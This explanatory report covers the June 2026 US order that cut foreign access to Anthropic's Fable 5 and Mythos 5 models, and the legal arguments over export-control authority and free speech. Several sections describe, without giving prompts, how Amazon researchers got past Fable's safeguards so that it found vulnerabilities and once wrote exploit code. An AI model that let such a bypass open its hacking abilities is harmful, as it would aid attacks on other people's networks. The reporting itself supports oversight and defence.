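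## Why were foreign nationals cut off from two Claude models in June 2026?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the cut-off on 12 June 2026 because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on his letter. Amazon had raised a more immediate alarm after its researchers got round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the bypass minor, but officials treated it as serious. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the technique and promised to work more closely with the government.

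### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, less than three months after it had withheld Mythos Preview from the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Testers from Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak.

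Two anonymous sources close to Anthropic say officials knew about the release of Fable 5 in advance. One told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and had approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the other's claim that Anthropic had told officials the release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic did not need formal approval, because Executive Order 14409, then a week old, made such reviews voluntary.

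That week, Amazon's researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from finding, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

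The government may have prompted the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has not publicly confirmed Jassy's role. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, GeekWire reported, so it stood to lose money if Fable failed.

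Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's research report exists and led to the order. Jassy's calls are known only from press reports based on unnamed sources.

On Friday, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A company source said the officials called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic did not withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

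### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story. He did not order a worldwide shutdown, but the requirement took effect immediately, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

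Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, and so could not exclude foreign nationals while still serving Americans. Blocking every foreign country would not have been enough, since foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer in Texas, would still have had access. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Mythos 5 had only a few users, all chosen partners, so checking nationality would have been easier for that model. But large American companies employ foreign nationals, and each partner would have had to keep those employees from using the model. Lutnick later removed this difficulty by exempting them.

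The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, cites a New York Times report that it could stop employees in Canada or Britain from using the models. An engineer in California on a work visa could have helped to build Fable 5 and then needed a government licence to use it. Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, had lost access to the company's models because of his nationality. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explained that the ban did not apply to him because he had a green card.

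### What was the bypass?

The two sides disagree about the bypass itself and about what happened on the day of the order.

| Question | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It was narrow and found minor flaws that other models also find | It opened the way to the hacking abilities of Mythos |
| What did officials do before sending the letter? | They gave 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat | They spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate |
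| How did Anthropic respond? | It explained why the finding was not dangerous | It refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| Had a group linked to China used the models? | Officials did not raise this in talks about the bypass | They suspected so, according to unnamed sources |

Anthropic gave the more detailed account of the bypass. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said it had also seen a demonstration, which found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known.

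By 30 June Anthropic had repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Writing such code is closer to an attack than finding the flaw is. But all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

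Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic chose her as an outside reader, but it gave her Amazon's report itself rather than a summary.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the officials' side in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He also wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or take the model down, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks's account is partly second-hand, since he presents it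 as what he believes to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, where he says this.

Sacks also rejected the argument that the bypass was minor, because he thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. That would be a good answer if the technique gave access to Mythos's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's tests suggest it did not, at least in the cases Amazon recorded. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they don't show what a skilled attacker might have achieved with the same technique after another month of work. Still, the public evidence supports Anthropic on the narrow question of what the bypass did.

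Both sides' accounts of the negotiations imply that Amodei declined to withdraw Fable, but it is less clear whether he refused to repair it. Anthropic trained a new safeguard over the next two weeks or so, and could hardly have done that in 90 minutes. If the deadline was that short, as the company's source claimed, the demand to "fix it or withdraw it" left withdrawal as the only practical option.

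The suspicion about China has the least support. Semafor reported it, citing unnamed sources, and said it was unclear what evidence the government had.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, gave the most formal explanation at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him whether Jassy's concerns had prompted the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

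Jayapal pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done that analysis itself. He replied that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but is-informed letters don't need their formal approval.

Kessler's answer is compatible with the reports about Jassy, since Jassy's call could have prompted the evaluation. But the letter came little more than a day after the call, so either the evaluation was very quick or officials had begun it earlier.

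The NSA was uneasy about who was getting Mythos and was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, but the company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

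Outsiders had also gained access to a restricted version of Mythos in April, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. These episodes explain Kessler's word "dissemination" better than the Amazon report does. They may also explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 at all, since a way to bypass Fable's safeguards was a weak reason to withdraw a version available only to chosen partners.

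CAISI's role is harder to reconcile with the order. Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the body Kessler named as the government's assessor thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon got round. But CAISI may have reached this view only after the letter, and a model with strong safeguards can still reach the wrong partner.

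On the night of the order, an administration official gave another reason, that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Under that reasoning, Amazon's finding mattered mainly because it showed that outsiders might gain access to Mythos's abilities before federal networks were ready.

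### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. The same day, over 80 security specialists and company leaders, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, put their names to an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday the Anthropic staff met officials at the Commerce Department, among them the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security specialists consider impossible with current methods.

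Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but reserved the right to change the list of exempt organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

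The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the model with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which the company had built for the public.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had made one definite technical change, a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The company says that in the remaining cases Fable may reveal something, but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming and debugging.

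*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

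Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company offered government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside them. It would share its reports on misuse before publishing them and provide computing power for government research. It also set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Some of this extended nearly two years of cooperation with the government on testing models before release.

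Neither side has said which of these steps mattered most. The classifier addressed the complaint about Amazon's technique, but not the concern about partners with suspected ties to China. The promises did more to address that concern, because they gave officials an earlier view of what Anthropic planned to release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, thought the company also had a commercial reason to settle the dispute. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its best products.

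### Should one bypass be enough for a recall?

Anthropic argued on the night of the order that a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a model used by so many people. Applying that standard to everyone, the company wrote, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. No model can stay on sale if one jailbreak is enough for a recall and no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

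The government can reasonably reply that only safeguards keep Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. When somebody bypasses those safeguards, officials can't know within a few hours whether the weakness is minor. They can reverse a pause, unlike an attack on a bank or a power company. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

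Officials also disputed that their standard would stop the whole industry. One told Axios that other companies' models were below Mythos's level, and that only models at or above that level would have to go through the government. This answer fit the models available in June better than later ones, because rivals were catching up, and any developer that reached the same level would face the same rule and have the same imperfect safeguards.

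Anthropic had helped to make the government's case. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But Anthropic had said this about Mythos without its safeguards, and the dispute was about whether Amazon's technique removed enough of those safeguards to matter.

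Officials' uncertainty on 12 June could justify a pause of a few days. It is a weaker reason for an eighteen-day pause, because officials could have asked other models the same questions to see whether Fable's answers were unusual. A recall should depend on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, which is also the first criterion in the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed. The technique in Amazon's report adds far too little to justify a recall.

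Restricting access by nationality was also a poor remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to identify every foreigner, it could have complied with the letter and still left the jailbreak available to American criminals. The order made much more sense as a response to fears about foreign intelligence services, although Anthropic's rules already barred users in China.

Officials had reportedly demanded unbreakable guardrails, but they eventually accepted a safeguard that stops one known technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This was much closer to Anthropic's view of what is possible.

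The two sides were closer on whether the government should have such a power. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, but it did not consider this such a process. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler told the committee he expected more rules for frontier models and described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across government. Lawyers doubted that export law allowed the order, and one customer sued to overturn it.

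### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Some critics suspected a different motive, linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time an American company had received that label. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

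Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order. Fortune (2026) reported that two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every passing day proved it right. The post does not show that he had any part in the Commerce Department's decision. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or reflected an extreme concern for security.

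The main argument that the order was retaliation is that only Anthropic received one, even though Jassy had reportedly warned about every developer's models and other models could do what Fable did in Amazon's report. The evidence against retaliation is that the administration had approved a long list of Mythos users that spring, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, and that it lifted the controls within three weeks, while the dispute was still in court.

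Even if nobody wanted revenge, the quarrel could also have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic. On 12 June they had to decide within hours whether to accept the company's assurance that the bypass was minor. The Pentagon dispute had already soured relations, and the longer list of Mythos partners had damaged the security agencies' trust in the company.

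## Did export-control law permit the order?

Export-control law probably didn't permit all of the order. The Commerce Department had a reasonable legal argument for keeping Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign military spies, but a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign national who used them over the internet. A challenger might still have lost, because Congress left the courts little power to review export decisions. An American customer of Anthropic sued but dropped its case after Commerce lifted the controls, so it never got a ruling.

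Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on dual-use exports, and on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under it. To defend the order in court, the government would have had to show that those rules covered the models and that using the models through the API was an export. It would also have had to show that the danger fell under a ground Lutnick cited, and explain how a letter to one company could bar foreigners everywhere from using the models.

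### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which concerns emerging technology. That section, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by "informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore expressly allowed Commerce to use a letter.

However, the section covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a slow procedure. The president leads a review with several departments to identify technologies essential to national security. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in America, and whether the control would stop it from spreading. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

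Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Commerce's letter arrived, so the department could not have completed a comment period on it. Commerce might have relied on an earlier review of a wider category of AI, but published accounts of the letter don't mention one. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the procedure, what allowed him to bypass it if he hadn't, and what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler of BIS later told Congress that letters like Commerce's don't need other departments' approval, but that doesn't show that anyone had identified the technology beforehand.

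Lutnick's other ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, requires no such review. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of "an unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. The risk must involve China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea. The item need not be on the government's control list.

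The regulation defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as work on weapons and other military items that supports a military intelligence service. But a risk that the item will go to such a service, an "end user", is enough on its own. Commerce therefore didn't have to show that anyone would build Fable into a weapon. It could have argued that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, might use Fable to break into American networks.

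Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis, and state hackers had already used older Claude models. Lutnick's letter did not make that case and, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. This omission matters less than it would in an ordinary regulatory dispute, because the text of section 744.22 doesn't require the bureau to give a company its evidence.

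### What did Anthropic export?

The Act covers goods, software and technology, and defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. Mayer Brown believed that Commerce had never before claimed control over a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code. The letter didn't name any item whose development, production or use depended on Fable or Mythos.

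Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but distinguished three things the government might be trying to control. The table draws on his *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and on the other lawyers' analyses.

| What Commerce might control | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights |
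| Answers containing controlled technical information | Foreign users who ask for that information | The letter did not single out any such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had treated similar use of cloud software as a service, not an export |

A control on the weights has the best legal support, because a foreign engineer who can copy them has the whole model. It would not have affected public access, but, as Rozenshtein pointed out, it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from repairing the safeguards that worried officials.

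The argument about answers has some merit. If Claude explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled cyberattack tool, that explanation may itself be controlled. But most answers contain no such information. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the answers did not yet exist when Commerce wrote its letter, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

The sentence from Lutnick's letter that News Times quotes requires a licence for the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models and doesn't mention ordinary use over the internet. Anthropic could in principle have kept serving foreign customers on the theory that they never received an export, but this would have been very risky. Commerce can impose civil penalties on a company for aiding an illegal export even if the company didn't know it was illegal, a position that the courts left standing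 in a case brought by FedEx. Lutnick's second letter also suggests that he meant to include ordinary use. Axios reported that it lifted the licence requirement for "deemed exports" of Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, an exemption that would have helped them little if using a hosted model was never an export.

The strongest argument for treating use of a model as a release is that use makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations don't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a conversation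 with Claude a release.

The comparison is good but not decisive. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude were a real attempt to copy it. But copying a model this way, known as distillation, takes a great many answers, so the risk could justify controls on bulk users without making a foreign employee's single request for spreadsheet help an export.

Anthropic also had a possible defence in section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts software that its maker has widely disseminated. The essay calls this "a plausible out", but claiming to have distributed the model widely would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, that its customers never received the model.

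### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already considered remote use of software in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions about the rules. In the first, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check in June.

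But those customers ran their own programs, and the provider couldn't see what they were doing. Anthropic can monitor requests, and its own model does the work. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that answering questions about software flaws is different from renting out a computer.

The 2011 opinion applied the same approach to deemed exports. Because the cloud provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, it did not make a deemed export either. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) reviewed the bureau's second attempt at the subject unfavorably and found "no clear victor". The opinion gives Anthropic only limited help because the technology in dispute was Anthropic's own model, not its customers' data.

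The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closer to the Claude case. A company asked about a cloud-based store where customers used all the features of a program without downloading it. The bureau answered that this involved no export of software. The foreign user sent data to an American server and got processed data back, much as a Claude user sends a prompt and gets a reply. The answer held even for foreign government users of certain restricted encryption programs. But the bureau also wrote, without explaining what it meant, that "there may be export of technology in this context". The government could use that sentence to argue that some of Claude's answers are exports.

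Thomas DeButts, a lawyer writing soon after the 2014 opinion, read it as confirming that companies selling software over the internet could let customers use even controlled software in the cloud without exporting it (DeButts 2014). According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The opinions are strong evidence of how the government had understood its own rules, but they give companies weaker legal protection, because the bureau wrote each one for a single company on particular facts and warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts might bring different duties.

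The 2009 opinion also mentioned section 744.6, which restricts how Americans may help certain foreign weapons programmes and can apply to a service even when nothing is exported. By 2024 the section also covered help to military intelligence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to more kinds of military and intelligence users. An order to Anthropic under this section would have suited a hosted model much better, because Commerce would not have had to treat a conversation as an export. But it would not have justified excluding users outside the section's scope, such as a hospital in Germany.

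### What a pending bill suggests

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover such use, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it.

This argument appeals to common sense, but it probably would not have won in court. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and the views of one chamber in 2026 are poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument about another export bill in 2022.

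### Could one letter exclude every foreigner?

Section 744.22 covers the military intelligence services of particular countries, but Lutnick used it against foreigners of every nationality, a use Mayer Brown called "without precedent". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the letter became public, also found the order new, but only in its breadth, since Commerce had long sent such letters to chip companies.

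The government's best answer relies on the word "diversion". A control limited to Russia might not keep out a Russian officer, who could use a German address or buy an account from a reseller. Anthropic's admission that it couldn't reliably identify foreign users strengthens this argument. But the officer could also use an American's account, so the same argument would justify barring Americans, and the order left them free to use both models.

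The regulation's licensing policy also shows that it was poorly suited to a worldwide order. Officials are supposed to presume that they will refuse applications under section 744.22, which is sensible when the likely recipient is the GRU. If they had applied that policy to the June order, they would have had to presume against a Canadian bank that wanted to check its payment software, even if nobody suspected the bank of anything.

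Section 4817 has no such list of countries, so it better supports a worldwide control, but it is also the ground that requires the earlier public review. The government could have narrowed the order to avoid the geographical problem, or carried out the review to avoid the procedural one. For the future, Mayer Brown suggested publishing a control under 0Y521, a holding category of the export list. Every developer would then know which technical features made a model subject to the rules.

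Treasury could not easily have used its sanctions powers instead. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the Harvard Law Review essay found no sanctions equivalent of the is-informed letter. The sanctions statute also protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from control.

### Why the government might have won anyway

People who challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary, badly explained or based on a wrong reading of the law. Congress excluded decisions under the export-control statute from such review. A company can still claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but these claims rarely succeed.

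The leading cases come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx challenged Commerce's practice of penalising carriers that didn't know a shipment was illegal. The company had earlier paid $370,000 and then $500,000 to settle charges that it had carried goods abroad without the required licences. The court required proof that an agency had "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", not just made an ordinary mistake about the meaning of a statute, and FedEx lost.

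Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), which helps the government even more. Commerce had barred a textile company in Xinjiang from receiving American exports because it concluded that the company used forced labour. The company argued that the provision on lists of barred recipients covered dangers like weapons and terrorism, not human rights. The judges found enough authority in a general clause that lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the statute, unless the law forbids it. They also wrote that courts owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

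Government lawyers could have used that reasoning to defend the June letter. They could have argued that even if nobody had reviewed Fable under section 4817, Congress never expressly banned Commerce from controlling a technology without that review. The advisory opinions would have been little help to a challenger, because the judges doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. The judges also refused to infer a clear prohibition from the pending bill that the textile company cited.

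In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court has since told judges to stop accepting an agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it was reasonable. But that decision interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress had barred exporters from using to challenge export controls.

The 2022 cases don't settle whether using Claude is an export. FedEx had carried aircraft parts, and the textile company wanted to receive American goods, so nobody disputed that exports were involved. The general clause lets Commerce do what is necessary to carry out the export statute. If answering a prompt is not an export, a challenger could argue that the clause gives Commerce no power over it. This seems to be the best argument against the order as a whole, though a judge would have to find the statute clear enough to meet the strict test.

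Under section 4817, Commerce also "may not control" anything protected by the sanctions law's exemptions, which include the one for informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay, by contrast, describes that exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. The prohibition doesn't apply to section 744.22. It also isn't clear that Claude's answers qualify for the exemption, because Treasury has applied it to material that already exists, and Claude writes its answers on request.

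### When is an access limit a prior restraint?

A company can still make a constitutional claim despite the bar on ordinary review. The most important one here concerns the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A prior restraint is an official order that stops speech before it happens, for example by requiring a licence to publish. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional, even when the government cites national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

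The closest precedents for AI come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption programs as controlled exports. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to put his program's source code online, but officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 an appeals court in California ruled that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another and officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they decided it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech but accepted that security concerns could sometimes justify restricting it.

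Hoefer writes that the debates after those lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code. They left open how far the First Amendment limits that power, which matters most for open-weight models. A rule requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights would closely resemble the one Bernstein challenged. The government would argue that weights are more like a machine part than an essay, because nobody reads billions of numbers the way people read source code. That argument would be harder to make about the research papers and code that developers publish with the weights.

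A limit on API access is less clearly a prior restraint, because the developer isn't trying to publish the model. A challenger would have to show that the order blocked protected speech in conversations with the model. Anthropic might claim Claude's answers as its own speech, although it doesn't write them or know them in advance. Users have a simpler claim, since the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information, including from abroad. That right would help Americans and foreigners living in the United States, but not foreign citizens abroad, who have no First Amendment rights under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling.

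The government would also argue that it restricted Fable for what the model could do, not for any opinion it might express. Courts are more lenient towards such rules, but they still ask whether a rule blocks far more speech than necessary. The June order was meant to keep hackers away from Fable, but it also stopped a French student in Texas from using the model to improve an essay. A limit on security work alone would have been much easier to defend.

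If a court treated the order as requiring a licence to speak, the order's procedure would count heavily against it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Lutnick imposed his requirement "until further notice". His letter lifting it set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm is not a neutral source, because it represented the company that sued over the order.

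### The Legion LegalTech case

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had paid for access to Fable 5 and used the model to build and run its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked the judge to cancel the directive and indicated it would also seek an injunction to stop officials from enforcing it.

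Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute and that giving someone access to a hosted model was not a release. It also argued that the legal protection for informational materials applied. The government could have replied that Anthropic, not Commerce, had decided to shut out Legion's American staff. But the order directly covered Legion's Canadian employees, which would have weakened that defence.

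Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company then dropped its case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* links the dismissal to the return of international access. The case therefore ended without a judgment that the order was lawful. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Courts don't always accept that argument when officials could repeat what they did, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

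No court has decided whether an AI model is controlled technology, whether a prompt and its answer amount to an export, or whether the First Amendment protects access to a hosted model. No court has reviewed the evidence of a military-intelligence risk either. BIS still considers the power available. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

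## Who now decides which companies get new models early?

Formally, the developer of a powerful new model and the government choose its first users together, and the developer can decline to take part. But officials seem to have made the final decision on at least some lists of users since June 2026. The White House finished its rules in August and has kept them secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the choice is made now.

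### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a test for identifying the most dangerous models and a voluntary procedure for reviewing them.

The test is a classified benchmark, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models pass its threshold and become covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department. Under the Federal Register text, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

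A developer can ask for a decision on whether a model is covered while still building it. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against theft by insiders. Earlier drafts of the order set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

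Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can, for example, protect power grids and banks. The order doesn't limit how long they may have it before everyone else, so a developer could comply while giving officials a model for a month and partners another three months before releasing it to the public.

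Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested such an agency in the spring, according to an article in Just Security.

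The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department did not breach the clause when it used export-control law against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5, the order also gives nobody a right to sue the government, so a developer would need another law to sue under if officials made the voluntary review compulsory.

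### How the government held back GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first company to delay a model under the new policy, before the review procedure existed. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. On 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose order had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 offline less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI then released the model to only about 20 customers, according to an Associated Press report in The Journal, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The White House cleared a general release on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

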